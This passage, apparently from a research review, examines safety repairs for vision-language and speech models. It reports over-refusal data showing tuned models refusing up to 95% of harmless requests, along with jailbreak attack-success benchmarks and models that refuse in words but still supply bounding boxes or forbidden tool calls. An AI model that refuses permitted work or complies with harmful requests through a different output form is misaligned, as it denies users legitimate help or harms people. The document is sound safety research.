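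Qwen2-Audio, which dates from 2024, is the only model on which researchers tested all four repairs described here. RRS's designers report results only for Qwen models, and Rebellion's only for Qwen2-Audio. The test speech is mostly synthetic, so it includes little of the hesitation, emotion and background noise of real conversation. In *A Survey of Large Audio Language Models* (2026), Luo, Zhou and colleagues describe attack research as mature and defence research as underdeveloped. For now, a developer repairing a speech model can take ideas from the image literature, but has to measure safety and over-refusal on spoken inputs to that model.

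## What does the repair cost in helpfulness?

When researchers report that safety training does not reduce utility, they usually mean that capability scores stayed the same. Those scores can barely change even when wrong refusals rise sharply, because tests of science knowledge or image understanding contain few requests that look dangerous. If one question in a hundred looks risky and a model refuses every such question, its score falls by at most one point.

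### Flat scores, more refusals

The original VLGuard experiments show the problem. Zong and colleagues fine-tuned LLaVA-v1.5-7B on VLGuard alone, and then on VLGuard plus 5,000 ordinary examples from two sources.

| Training data | XSTest safe, answered | XSTest unsafe, answered | Harmful images, answered | Average on image benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety tuning | 91.2 | 26.5 | 72.6 | 61.4 |
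| VLGuard alone | 41.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 61.6 |
| VLGuard + 5,000 from LLaVA's data | 80.8 | 6.0 | 0.2 | 62.8 |
| VLGuard + 5,000 from Alpaca | 81.1 | 8.5 | 0.8 | 61.5 |

*In percent, with answers counted by phrase matching.*

Before safety tuning, the model answered 228 of XSTest's 250 safe prompts. After training on VLGuard alone, it answered 104, though its benchmark average rose slightly. Adding 5,000 examples from LLaVA's data raised the number answered to 202, which is still 26 fewer than before tuning, a loss the benchmark average does not reflect.

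Whether those 26 refusals are a cost of the repair depends on which model the tuned model is compared with. It still answers more of the safe prompts than its backbone, Vicuna-7B, which answered only 74.0%. The comparison is clearer with the two measures from the blank-image experiment: d′, how well refusals separate harmful from harmless requests, and c, the threshold for refusing.

| Model | Unsafe refused | Safe refused | d′ | c |
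|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B (backbone) | 90.5% | 26.0% | 1.95 | −0.33 |
| LLaVA-v1.5-7B | 73.5% | 8.8% | 1.98 | 0.36 |
| with VLGuard + 5,000 from LLaVA's data | 94.0% | 19.2% | 2.43 | −0.34 |

*Calculated from the XSTest results.*

Image training left the separation unchanged and moved the threshold towards answering. The repair moved the threshold back almost exactly to its position in the backbone. It also improved the separation, though with only 450 prompts some of that improvement could be chance. On this test, most of the added wrong refusals come from restoring the backbone's threshold.

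However, XSTest contains no images, and adding an image can further change how readily a model refuses, as the blank-image experiment showed for a LLaVA model trained with VLGuard.

### Far more refusals in newer models

MOSSBench measures over-refusal with images, and its results are much worse for a recent model, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, on which Rong and colleagues compared four defences. ECSO, the method in *Eyes Closed, Safety On*, leaves the weights unchanged and replaces the image with a caption if the model's first reply seems harmful. SafeGRPO is the team's own reinforcement learning method.

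| Defence | MOSSBench, harmless refused | Average safety score | Average capability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.0 | 89.3 | 78.0 |
| VLGuard | 95.0 | 97.0 | 16.9 |
| Think-in-Safety | 64.0 | 97.7 | 52.0 |
| ECSO | 26.3 | 95.7 | 78.0 |
| SafeGRPO | 20.0 | 99.0 | 78.8 |

*Refusals in percent; scores out of 100. The safety score averages three jailbreak tests.*

After VLGuard tuning, the model refused 285 of the 300 harmless requests, compared with 63 before. Think-in-Safety raised the number to 192. In return, the safety score rose by about eight points with either dataset. (*Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* cites these figures to show that its own method's increase was modest.)

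The capability score in this study also fell sharply, but much of the drop doesn't reflect lost knowledge. After VLGuard tuning, accuracy on POPE, a set of yes-or-no questions about what an image contains, fell from 87.4% to 19.2%, well below the roughly 50% expected from guessing. Rong and colleagues explain that the tuned model often stopped using the answer format that the tests require. Some of the wrong answers may also be refusals. But the score on MM-Vet, which asks open-ended questions, fell by half as well, so users would probably notice a real decline.

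The training recipe may have made matters worse. Rong and colleagues updated the whole backbone for three passes over the data and don't mention adding ordinary examples. Yousaf and colleagues used a lighter recipe, with LoRA and one and a half passes, and their VLGuard-tuned LLaVA-CoT kept its capability score but refused nearly all harmless requests. Capability can therefore stay flat or collapse when over-refusal is extreme, so measuring one is no substitute for measuring the other.

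Yousaf and colleagues also tested MSR-Align, another dataset of safety reasoning written by a stronger model. After training on it, LLaVA-CoT had an attack success rate of 11.7% and an over-refusal rate of 59.6%. Training on Think-in-Safety stopped more attacks than MSR-Align but caused more wrong refusals. Training on the model's own guided replies resulted in lower attack success and over-refusal rates than MSR-Align.

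Their evidence against outside teachers is that training on a teacher's replies changed the weights a lot and made the tuned model's output much less probable under the original model. This is only a correlation, and the wording of the training data may have contributed more simply. The prompt that Lou and colleagues used to generate Think-in-Safety's reasoning invited expressions such as "I need to be extremely careful here", and a model trained to reason in those words may well become hesitant.

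MOSSBench measures whether a model is willing to answer, not how useful its answer is. Under the judge's instructions in Rong and colleagues' test, any direct attempt to answer counts as compliance, however inaccurate. So does asking the user to confirm the request, but a reply that offers only alternatives counts as a refusal.

### Harmful answers prevented for each wrong refusal

Percentages hide how the benefit and the cost add up, because that depends on how many requests of each kind a model receives. Suppose that users send H requests about harmful images and S harmless requests that look suspicious. If tuning lowers the share of harmful requests answered from a₀ to a₁, and the share of harmless ones answered from b₀ to b₁, then

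$$\text{harmful answers prevented} = H\,(a_0 - a_1), \qquad \text{wrong refusals added} = S\,(b_0 - b_1)$$

For LLaVA-v1.5-7B with VLGuard and 5,000 examples from its own data, a falls from 0.726 to 0.002 and b from 0.912 to 0.808.

| Requests | Harmful answers prevented | Wrong refusals added |
|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful, 500 harmless | 72 | 52 |
| 1 harmful, 500 harmless | 0.7 | 52 |

The repair prevents about 1.4 harmful answers for each wrong refusal it causes when there are 100 harmful requests, but it causes about 72 wrong refusals for each harmful answer it prevents when there is only one. It prevents as many harmful answers as it causes wrong refusals when about one in eight of these requests is harmful.

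Annoying seventy-two users may be acceptable when the model is withholding help with a weapon, but not when it is declining to discuss a rude meme. A developer therefore needs to estimate how much harm an answer would do, as well as how common harmful requests are.

The example rests on several assumptions:

- Real requests get the same treatment as the test requests. XSTest's prompts are written to provoke wrong refusals, so the real rate may be lower. VLGuard's test images come from the same collections as its training images, so the protection may be weaker in practice.
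- The two rates belong together, although one comes from requests with images and the other from text alone.
- Every answer about a harmful image does harm, even an explanation of a hateful meme.
- Phrase matching correctly identifies refusals, and refused users don't get an answer by rewording the request.

The tuned model handled ordinary requests about as well as before. On harmless questions about harmless images, GPT-4V as judge preferred the model's replies to reference answers 18.8% of the time before tuning and 19.0% afterwards.

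The balance is much less favourable for LLaVA-CoT, a newer model. Think-in-Safety lowered its attack success rate by 55 percentage points and raised its over-refusal rate by 41. With 100 harmful and 500 harmless requests, that would prevent 55 harmful answers and add 205 wrong refusals. The two numbers would be equal if about 43% of requests were harmful. That share falls to 31% when the model is trained on its own guided replies.

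### Pragma-VL: different weights for different requests

Most safety training applies one balance between safety and helpfulness to every request. Wen, Yang and colleagues argue in *Pragma-VL* (ICLR 2026) that the balance should depend on the request. Their method teaches the model to notice risk in images and then rewards replies according to what each request calls for.

The training data extend BeaverTails-V, a set of safety examples with images. Six models wrote replies, and GPT-4o scored each one from −2 to 2 for helpfulness and for harmlessness. It also chose how much the two should count for that request. The combined score of a reply y to a request x is in essence

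$$r(x, y) = w_{\text{help}}(x)\, s_{\text{help}}(y) + w_{\text{safe}}(x)\, s_{\text{safe}}(y)$$

A refusal might score −2 for helpfulness and 2 for harmlessness. If the request is purely about helpfulness, the weights are 1 and 0, and the refusal's weighted score is −2. If the request is neutral, the weights are 0.5 each, and the score is 0. A reply that is both helpful and harmless gets 2 in either case, so a needless refusal scores lower than a good answer.

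GPT-4o repeated the scoring five times. When its scores were more consistent for one quality than the other, the method shifted some weight to that quality.

Before using these rewards, Wen and colleagues retrain the image encoder. Images carry labels for how severe their risk is, and a contrastive loss groups those with the same label:

$$L = -\sum_i \frac{1}{|P(i)|}\sum_{p \in P(i)} \log \frac{\exp(z_i \cdot z_p/\tau)}{\sum_{k\neq i} \exp(z_i \cdot z_k/\tau)}$$

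Here z is the encoder's vector for an image, P(i) is the set of other images in the batch with the same risk label as image i, and τ is a fixed scale. The loss falls as vectors for images with the same risk label move closer together and vectors for images with different labels move apart. The next step trains the model to describe the danger in images. In the last stage, a reward model learns to predict the scores, and reinforcement learning trains the multimodal model to produce responses that score highly.

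| Model and training | MM-SafetyBench ASR | SIUO, safe replies | SIUO, effective replies | MathVista |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 48.8 | 38.8 | 92.2 | 67.8 |
| DPO on the same data | 36.8 | 59.0 | 91.6 | 52.4 |
| Pragma-VL | 31.7 | 63.5 | 95.2 | 67.2 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 56.5 | 14.4 | 90.4 | 24.3 |
| DPO on the same data | 43.4 | 44.9 | 78.3 | 23.4 |
| Pragma-VL | 31.7 | 55.4 | 94.0 | 25.4 |

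*In percent. An "effective" reply does more than give a simple refusal.*

Pragma-VL improved safety more than DPO did. It also kept Qwen2.5-VL's maths score almost unchanged, while DPO lowered it by 15 points. Most of the gain on SIUO came from reinforcement learning, which raised Qwen2.5-VL's share of safe replies to 59.9% without the retrained encoder or the training in describing danger. The full method raised it to 63.5%.

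The evidence on helpfulness is incomplete. SIUO contains only risky requests, so its effective rate measures whether a model handles such requests constructively. It doesn't measure how often the model refuses harmless ones, and Wen and colleagues report no results on MOSSBench or XSTest. GPT-4o scored the training data and also judged the results, which may favour the method.

Pragma-VL is also expensive because it uses 16 A100 processors, replies from six models and five rounds of scoring for each reply. The tuned models still answered almost a third of MM-SafetyBench's harmful requests.

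### SAFE-PRO: asking when the intent is unclear

Some requests are neither clearly harmful nor clearly harmless. *When Reasoning Is Not Enough* (Cai, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who shows a picture of bleach and an acidic toilet cleaner and asks for help following the instructions on the labels. Using either one alone is fine, but mixing them releases chlorine gas. A model that must either answer or refuse has to guess what the user plans to do, so the paper's method, SAFE-PRO, trains the model to ask.

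At each reasoning step s, SAFE-PRO combines the model's uncertainty about its own words, PE, with an estimate of the risk, R, both between 0 and 1:

$$u(s) = 0.5\,\mathrm{PE}(s) + 0.5\,R(s)$$

If u reaches 0.65, the model stops and asks a question, up to three times per conversation. A small network reads R from the model's activations. It distinguished safe from unsafe reasoning better than uncertainty alone, scoring 0.89 against 0.61, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

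The training conversations come in pairs. The same question gets a harmless reply in one version and a reply that confirms the dangerous plan in the other, so the model learns to help or refuse accordingly. The reward in the final round of training is

$$R_{\text{total}} = 1.0\,R_{\text{safe}} + 0.2\,R_{\text{help}} - 0.3\,R_{\text{over}} + 0.05\,R_{\text{eff}}$$

where R_over is 1 if the model refuses a harmless request and R_eff is higher when it asks fewer questions. Refusing a harmless request can therefore cost 0.5, counting the lost helpfulness, while an extra question costs only 0.025.

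| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | MOSSBench, harmless refused | Attack success in dialogues |
|---|---|---|
| No safety training | 24.6 | not reported |
| SRPO | 38.4 | 41.2 |
| SAFE-PRO without questions | 35.2 | 38.5 |
| SAFE-PRO without the over-refusal penalty | 33.5 | 18.0 |
| SAFE-PRO | 19.7 | 15.8 |

*In percent. SRPO is the team's earlier method, which trains the model to prefer safe lines of reasoning.*

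SAFE-PRO refused fewer harmless requests than the untuned model and gave far fewer unsafe answers than SRPO. The over-refusal penalty does not seem to have made the model less safe, since removing it made both measures worse.

The scoring may partly explain the MOSSBench result. Cai and colleagues say they follow the benchmark's own measure, and the instructions that Rong and colleagues describe as official count a request for confirmation as compliance. SAFE-PRO could therefore lower its refusal rate by asking a question where another model would refuse. A question is usually better for the user than a refusal, but it doesn't answer the request. Cai and colleagues report an average of 0.62 questions per dialogue on their own test, where every request lacks a crucial fact, but they don't report how often the model asks a question on MOSSBench.

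Asking also works better against accidents than against misuse. In the tests, simulated users with dangerous plans openly confirm them, but a real person with bad intentions could give the harmless answer, and the model would continue.

Cai and colleagues point out another gap. When the model is completely confident, PE is 0 and u can't exceed 0.5, however high the risk. The model then never asks, even though the question should catch confident wrong assumptions. Lowering the threshold would close the gap but cause more interruptions.

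### Must safety and utility conflict?

*Two Birds, One Projection* (Han, Seol and colleagues, 2026) argues that safety and utility don't inherently conflict. Han and colleagues think that joining an image encoder to a backbone imperfectly creates a bias that harms both, so removing the bias should improve both. Their method, TBOP, removes it while the model runs, without changing the weights.

Like CMRM, TBOP measures how a blank image changes a model's activations. For each text xᵢ in a sample, it calculates

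$$d_i = h(x_i, \text{blank}) - h(x_i)$$

It then finds the 32 main directions among these differences using singular value decomposition. With those directions as the columns of V, the corrected activation is

$$\tilde h = (I - VV^{\top})\,h$$

CMRM subtracts a shift of a chosen size. TBOP removes everything along the 32 directions, so there is no size to set. This removal does no damage if everything useful lies outside those directions. The paper assumes that this condition holds in its derivation and relies on experiments to support the assumption.

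| Model | MM-SafetyBench ASR | HADES ASR | MM-Vet | ScienceQA | MME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 38.9 → 5.1 | 39.1 → 5.5 | 41.9 → 44.0 | 57.2 → 63.1 | 1,715 → 1,870 |
| LLaVA-1.6-13B | 32.9 → 2.6 | 28.9 → 1.7 | 45.6 → 50.0 | 59.8 → 65.2 | 1,773 → 1,799 |

*Before and after TBOP. All columns but MME are in percent.*

These are strong results for a method that needs only one pass through the model. Han and colleagues also found that the main directions from safety questions and from ordinary questions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.6. Pushing activations further along either direction reduced both safety and utility.

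But the paper's own ablation weakens the idea of a single shared cause. When the 32 directions came only from MME's ordinary questions, the attack success rate fell only from 38.6% to 36.5%. When they came only from MM-SafetyBench's harmful questions, it fell to 7.1%, and the MME score also rose. If one bias were behind both problems, ordinary questions should have revealed it about as well as harmful ones. Two directions with a cosine of 0.6 can still differ substantially, since they share only 36% of their squared length. The part that matters for refusals seems to lie mostly in what they don't share.

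Some of the gain in utility may also come from correcting the model's preference for certain answers rather than from better understanding of images. TBOP corrects the last layer's output at the last input token, so it directly changes only the first token of the reply. On MME's yes-or-no questions and ScienceQA's multiple-choice questions, that token can be the whole answer. Han and colleagues report that strengthening the bias TBOP removes made the model answer "No" to everything.

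In the blank-image experiment, the image made more configurations stricter than looser, which weakens the argument because it also assumes that an image makes a model less safe. If an image has made a model stricter, removing the image's effect could reduce over-refusal but could also bring back harmful answers.

Most importantly, the main experiments measure utility only by capability benchmarks. They support the claim that a defence need not make a model worse at science questions, though several other methods in this literature do. They don't test whether the model still answers harmless requests that look harmful, where safety and helpfulness conflict most. Running TBOP on MOSSBench would be a simple way to test this.

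There, moving the threshold only trades one kind of error for the other. To reduce both, a repair has to make the model better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. SafeGRPO is the clearest example so far, because it raised Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking's safety score by almost ten points while refusals on MOSSBench stayed about the same. Its reward also depends on answering harmless requests, so the model can't do well just by becoming more cautious. Although the dataset is small, the model had to generate eight replies to each prompt during training, which takes considerably more computation than fine-tuning on ready-made replies.

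## Does the repair reach inputs and outputs it was not trained on?

A model in use will receive requests that its safety training didn't cover. They may involve a new kind of harm, combine modalities in a new way, or call for a new form of output, such as a location in an image instead of a sentence. The model itself may also change, because developers and users often train it further. The evidence on these four cases is uneven. Two papers from 2026 test repairs on joint inputs of image, speech and text, and one tests them on a new form of output. A handful of small experiments cover new kinds of harm. Several studies show that later training can weaken a model's safety, but none of them started from a model repaired with cheap safety fine-tuning.

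### Joint inputs of image, speech and text

*Omni-SafetyBench* (Pan, Fu and colleagues, 2026) is the main test of new modality combinations. It contains 23,328 cases, made by converting 972 harmful requests from five existing datasets into 24 versions each. The requests fall into eight categories, such as fraud and hate speech. Four versions use a single modality: text, image, video or audio. Eight combine text with an image, a video or speech, and the other twelve combine text and speech with an image or a video. The pictures show the harmful phrase as readable words, a generated scene, or both.

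Pan and colleagues also ask the model to describe each input, and score only the cases it understood, so that a misunderstanding doesn't count as safety. Among those, C-ASR is the share of requests that get a harmful reply and C-RR is the share that the model refuses. The safety score for one version combines the two:

$$s = \frac{(1-\text{C-ASR})\,(1+0.5\,\text{C-RR})}{1.5}$$

A model that refuses everything scores 1, and a model that neither refuses nor gives harmful replies scores 0.67. The cross-modal consistency score then measures how much s varies over the N versions:

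$$\text{CMSC} = e^{-5\sigma}, \qquad \sigma = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(s_i-\mu)^2}$$

where μ is the average of the safety scores. If a model scores 0.9 on half the versions and 0.7 on the other half, σ is 0.1 and its consistency is 0.61. Five language models judge the replies by majority vote, and people settle the three-to-two splits.

| Model | One modality | Two | Three | Average safety score | Consistency |
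|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Omni-30B | 11.2 | 21.5 | 24.2 | 0.67 | 0.62 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 18.4 | 28.8 | 33.5 | 0.56 | 0.72 |
| MiniCPM-o-2.6 | 17.6 | 47.3 | 60.2 | 0.43 | 0.45 |
| VITA-1.5 | 5.1 | 36.8 | 36.6 | 0.61 | 0.42 |
| Unified-IO2 | 60.3 | 57.8 | 64.9 | 0.30 | 0.83 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 5.9 | 25.6 | 36.8 | 0.59 | 0.55 |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 7.3 | 9.3 | 11.3 | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 6.8 | 19.8 | 27.5 | 0.78 | 0.79 |

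*The first three columns give C-ASR in percent. For Gemini-3-Pro, the published rates and the formula give an average safety score of about 0.69, not 0.78.*

Of the eleven models tested, only Qwen3-Omni, Gemini-2.5-Pro and Gemini-3-Pro scored above 0.6 on both safety and consistency. A high consistency score alone doesn't show that a model is safe, since Unified-IO2 got the highest one by being about equally unsafe everywhere.

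All eleven models had lower safety scores on joint audio-visual inputs than on single modalities. But in ten of them, C-ASR rose more between one modality and two than between two and three, so most of the weakness appears once text is paired with a picture or a recording. Pan and colleagues also note that seven of the eleven models did worst on an audio-visual version. That is weak evidence, because half of the versions are audio-visual and chance alone would produce five or six such models.

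Omni-SafetyBench contains no harmless requests, so a model that refused everything would get perfect scores. It also doesn't test harm that arises only from combining modalities, because its joint inputs repeat the same harmful request in several of them. *MCBench* (2026) introduces another safety benchmark for models that process images, sounds and speech together. The paper distinguishes it from Omni-SafetyBench, which measures whether models refuse explicitly harmful requests.

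### Repairs tested on joint inputs

Pan and colleagues also used their benchmark to test repairs of MiniCPM-o-2.6. They trained copies of the model on two text-only preference datasets and on VLGuard and SPA-VL, which contain images but no audio.

| Safety data | Text | Image and text | Speech and text | Image, speech and text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.6 | 62.3 | 49.8 | 61.3 |
| HH-Harmless (text) | 5.7 | 40.5 | 26.8 | 40.1 |
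| PKU-SafeRLHF (text) | 7.8 | 50.4 | 36.5 | 51.8 |
| VLGuard | 5.6 | 13.6 | 16.9 | 25.2 |
| SPA-VL | 5.7 | 15.6 | 16.9 | 20.1 |

*C-ASR in percent. The images show the harmful phrase as readable words.*

Pan and colleagues stress that each dataset helped most on the kind of input it contains, but the transfer to other inputs was still large. Training on VLGuard removed about two thirds of the harmful replies to speech with text, and nearly three fifths of those to all three modalities together. It helped more with speech than training on either text dataset. Accuracy on OmniBench, a general test of omni-modal understanding, fell by one to two points. The team didn't measure over-refusal, which rose sharply when other researchers trained newer vision-language models on VLGuard.

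Three defences that leave the weights unchanged did less well. With them, C-ASR on the joint inputs was still between 34% and 53%.

The lack of sound in VLGuard explains little of the remaining weakness. Pan and colleagues converted HH-Harmless and VLGuard into four forms (text, image with text, speech with text, and all three together) and trained a separate copy of the model on each. Training on the matching form worked only slightly better than training on the original data, with the smallest improvement on joint inputs. The researchers suggest that harmful joint inputs take more reasoning to recognise, so the same number of examples achieves less.

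In *SafeNexus*, Yu, Shen and colleagues (2026) looked for neurons that support refusals in every modality. They ranked the neurons in each layer by how strongly they contributed to the layer's output on harmful requests, and excluded those that ranked as highly on harmless ones. They kept only the neurons that met these criteria for text, images and speech. Switching these off in Qwen2.5-Omni-7B raised the attack success rate on Omni-SafetyBench from 29.1% to 45.2%, while switching off random neurons raised it only to 30.4%. Accuracy on OmniBench didn't change.

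This supports the idea of a partly shared refusal mechanism, as does Li and colleagues' finding that neurons identified with text also affect refusals of pictures. One weakness is that the harmful requests in the search included an instruction to refuse and the harmless ones didn't, so some of the neurons may respond to that instruction rather than to harm.

The repair in *SafeNexus* uses LoRA to train only the shared neurons, changing less than 0.05% of the backbone's weights. The training data come from 472 of Omni-SafetyBench's original requests, and the test uses 500 others.

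| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | Text | Image and text | Speech and text | Image, speech and text | Harmless text refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added safety training | 1.8 | 51.2 | 23.2 | 40.0 | 41.3 |
| SARSteer | 0.6 | 22.2 | 8.2 | 17.2 | 59.3 |
| SPA-VL | 0.4 | 15.0 | 5.0 | 14.4 | 49.0 |
| SafeNexus | 0.2 | 11.2 | 3.4 | 3.6 | 41.0 |

*Attack success rate in percent, except the last column, which gives refusals on OKTest, a set of 300 harmless text requests with alarming words.*

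SafeNexus had the best results, but its training data included joint image and speech inputs from the same benchmark. SPA-VL is a better test of transfer because it contains no sound. It cut the rate on joint inputs from 40.0% to 14.4%, but hardly helped VITA-1.5 (32.6% to 31.6%). On MiniCPM-o-2.6, Yu and colleagues report a fall from 69.4% to 51.0%, while Pan and colleagues report a fall from 61.3% to 20.1%. The two teams used different versions of the pictures and recordings and different judges, and only Pan and colleagues excluded inputs the model had misunderstood. Whether an image repair covers joint inputs seems to depend heavily on the model and the details of training.

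SafeNexus was tested on one new modality, video, which neither its neuron search nor its training had used. On Omni-SafetyBench's videos, Qwen2.5-Omni's attack success rate fell from 33.4% to 6.2%. On a separate benchmark that pairs a harmless-sounding question with a harmful video, it fell only from 30.6% to 16.6%. VITA-1.5's rate fell from 27.8% to zero on Omni-SafetyBench's videos and from 33.7% to 22.7% on the separate benchmark. Part of the improvement on Omni-SafetyBench therefore probably comes from familiarity with how its requests are built.

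Yu and colleagues also compared their repair with ordinary LoRA training on the same data. The average attack success rate for Qwen2.5-Omni was 4.6% with their method and 8.9% with ordinary LoRA. But they trained ordinary LoRA at a tenth of the learning rate, so the comparison doesn't show that restricting training to a few neurons is better. Their comparison with randomly chosen neurons is fairer, because it used the same settings. Training those neurons gave a rate of 21.0%, so the choice of neurons matters.

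Two other projects aim to cover several modalities at once. *Omni-Safety under Cross-Modality Conflict* (2026) describes small adapters that adjust the strength of a refusal direction for each input. *OmniGuard* (2025) presents a separate model that classifies text, images, video and audio as safe or unsafe, and reports that training it to reason about safety works for audio too. But a classifier has an easier task because it doesn't have to write a refusal or a helpful answer. Closer alignment between modalities can also carry weaknesses from one to another, as Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Alignment Curse*.

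### When the answer is a point or a box

Many vision-language models can mark a location in an image with a point or a bounding box, a task called visual grounding. A software agent can then click on that location, or a robot can move towards it, so a harmful answer may lead directly to a harmful action. *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* (October 2026) tests whether models refuse harmful grounding requests as reliably as they refuse harmful questions.

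The researchers built 15,401 pairs of harmful requests. Both requests in a pair use the same image and have the same purpose, but one asks for an answer in words and the other for a location. In one pair, the user asks which group of people in a street scene uses drugs. The model replied in words that the image gives no evidence of drug use, but when the user asked for a box instead, it supplied one.

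The pairs cover direct harm (659 pairs from VLSU), questions that invite a stereotype (14,578 from BBQ-V), and physical dangers involving robots (164 from Asimov-2.0).

| Kind of harm and answer | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Molmo2-8B | Qwen3-VL-8B | VisionReasoner-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct harm: words | 93.6 | 56.8 | 45.3 | 78.0 | 41.0 |
| Direct harm: location | 74.1 | 7.7 | 1.6 | 9.7 | 3.9 |
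| Bias: words | 88.9 | 73.4 | 42.3 | 88.8 | 86.1 |
| Bias: location | 40.9 | 5.3 | 21.8 | 15.0 | 0.6 |
| Physical danger: words | 86.0 | 27.4 | 39.6 | 45.7 | 20.1 |
| Physical danger: location | 39.6 | 3.7 | 12.2 | 4.9 | 3.0 |

*Percentage of harmful requests refused.*

Every model refused less often when asked for a location, with an average gap of 31 to 59 percentage points depending on the kind of harm. The true gap may be larger because the judge, Gemini 3.5 Flash, counted a mark on a clearly irrelevant object as a refusal, even if the model had tried and failed to find the target.

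VisionReasoner writes out its reasoning before it answers. On the bias requests, its reasoning favoured refusal 64.5% of the time, but it marked a target in more than 99% of cases. Lou and colleagues found that other reasoning models also sometimes gave an unsafe answer after safe reasoning.

One explanation is that the output format leaves no natural place for a refusal. To test this, the researchers added a system prompt that told models to refuse harmful requests and let them return dummy coordinates when they did. Qwen3-VL's refusal rate on grounding requests rose to 39.5% for direct harm but fell to 11.8% for bias. The prompt also made it refuse, in words, 43.7% of the harmless questions in the direct-harm category, up from zero. Permission to refuse therefore doesn't solve the problem, though the format may contribute to it.

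### Training refusals in the new form

The researchers then fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-8B's backbone on a small mixture of examples. It contained 120 refusals, 100 of them to grounding requests, and 1,400 harmless requests that resembled harmful ones, paired with the model's own answers. It also included 1,548 ordinary grounding tasks to preserve the model's ability to locate things. The researchers repeated the training with parts of the mixture removed to find out which parts mattered.

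| Training data | Number of refusals | Direct harm: location | Bias: location | Physical danger: location | Direct harm: words | MOSSBench, harmless refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 9.7 | 15.0 | 4.9 | 78.0 | 15.3 |
| Full mixture | 120 | 96.5 | 92.8 | 68.9 | 92.9 | 24.7 |
| Safety data in words only | 20 | 1.8 | 0.0 | 3.0 | 86.5 | 27.3 |
| Safety data for grounding only | 100 | 94.2 | 91.7 | 71.3 | 95.6 | 55.0 |
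| No harmless look-alikes | 120 | 99.8 | 99.8 | 100.0 | 99.4 | 91.3 |

*Refusal rates in percent. All trained versions also had the 1,548 ordinary grounding tasks.*

After training on safety examples answered only in words, the model refused more direct-harm questions but almost no grounding requests. Its refusal rate for direct-harm grounding requests fell from 9.7% before this training to 1.8%, so the training made it less safe on those requests. The researchers conclude that learning to refuse in words doesn't teach the model to refuse when it is asked for locations. The training data contained only 20 refusals, against 100 for the grounding-only version, but they argue that this difference can't fully explain the result, because 20 were enough to raise refusals in words.

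The ordinary grounding tasks may be another cause. They all ended in coordinates, while every refusal in this version answered a question in words. A model could fit such data by always supplying a location when asked for one. This resembles the likely problem in Zong and colleagues' text-only training, where nearly every example with an image ended in an answer. A run with the worded refusals but without the ordinary grounding tasks would test this, but the study doesn't include one.

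Transfer worked much better in the other direction. Training on safety examples for grounding alone also raised the refusal rate on direct-harm questions that call for answers in words, from 78.0% to 95.6%. But the model also refused 55.0% of MOSSBench's harmless requests, which call for answers in words too. The 100 grounding refusals alone don't explain this, because the full mixture contained the same 100 and the model trained on it refused 24.7%. The grounding-only version lacked the 1,000 harmless questions that the full mixture answers in words, so harmless examples, like refusals, apparently have to cover each form of output.

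On the measures used in the blank-image experiment, the full mixture raised the separation d′ from about 1.0 to 3.6 for direct-harm grounding requests and their harmless controls. On MOSSBench, Qwen3-VL's refusals of the harmful counterparts to the benchmark's harmless requests rose from 73.8% to 85.2%, but d′ barely moved (1.66 to 1.73), while the threshold c fell from 0.19 to −0.18. The model became much better at telling harmful from harmless grounding requests, but on MOSSBench it mostly became more willing to refuse. VisionReasoner showed the same pattern on MOSSBench. The difference may be partly due to the choice of tests, because the direct-harm requests come from the same dataset as some of the training examples, while MOSSBench was entirely new.

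Accuracy on PointArena, a test of ordinary grounding, barely changed (65.5% before and 65.4% after). The researchers also trained versions whose refusals keep the usual output structure, with an explanation and a dummy box in the corner of the image. This stops software that needs coordinates from failing when the model refuses. The software still has to recognise the dummy box, because otherwise an agent might click in the corner.

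The study also cites experiments in which language models refused in words while making the forbidden tool call. For image generation in ChatGPT Images 2.5, OpenAI uses a monitor separate from the generator. It checks the input text and images as well as the finished picture, and blocks anything that breaks the rules. Such a monitor doesn't depend on refusals transferring to a new form of output, but it adds computation to every request.

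### New kinds of harm

The repair seems to extend more easily to new harm categories than to new forms of output. VLGuard-trained LLaVA refused privacy violations missing from its training data, though that experiment had no matching harmless images. The grounding study provides better evidence because it trained some versions of Qwen3-VL on only one of two kinds of harm and included harmless controls for the other.

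After training on direct harm alone, the model refused 73.4% of the bias requests for a location, up from 15.0%, and only 3.3% of the harmless controls. After training on bias alone, it refused 78.5% of the direct-harm requests, up from 9.7%, and 4.0% of the controls. A model that had learned to refuse grounding requests in general would have refused far more of the controls. So refusal in the new form spread to another kind of harm, with little loss of helpfulness on these tests.

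None of the training data covered the physical dangers in Asimov-2.0, and the results there were less consistent. The full mixture raised refusals from 4.9% to 68.9%. Training on direct harm alone raised them to 82.9%, while training on bias alone raised them only to 25.6%. Training on more kinds of harm therefore didn't guarantee more refusals on a new kind, although each figure seems to come from a single training run.

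The model's existing tendency to refuse may explain part of this pattern. Before training, Qwen3-VL answering in words refused 91.7% of requests to endanger people, but only 28.2% of requests to damage the robot and 40.0% of requests to damage property. After training on the full mixture, it refused 97.2%, 59.0% and 64.0% of the matching grounding requests. The repair was most complete for the requests the model already refused most often, as one would expect if training mainly extends existing refusals to a new output. Refusals for robots and property also rose well above their starting rates in words, so training seems to have broadened what the model refuses too. Asimov-2.0 has no harmless controls, so some of that increase could be general caution.

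### Training the model again

A repair also has to last through later training. Even fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken refusals, as Cao and colleagues found in text models and Roh and colleagues found in audio models. For vision-language models, the most direct evidence comes from *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents*, but that study used harmful training data.

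The researchers fine-tuned Gemma3-4B with LoRA on 1,500 examples from a dataset of face photographs paired with racist answers. They then asked it ordinary, unrelated questions. A judge model scored each reply for misalignment from 0 to 100, where higher is worse, and the researchers kept the worst of three replies to each question. On questions about everyday images, the average score rose from 1.4 before training to 70.7 after training with a LoRA rank of 128.

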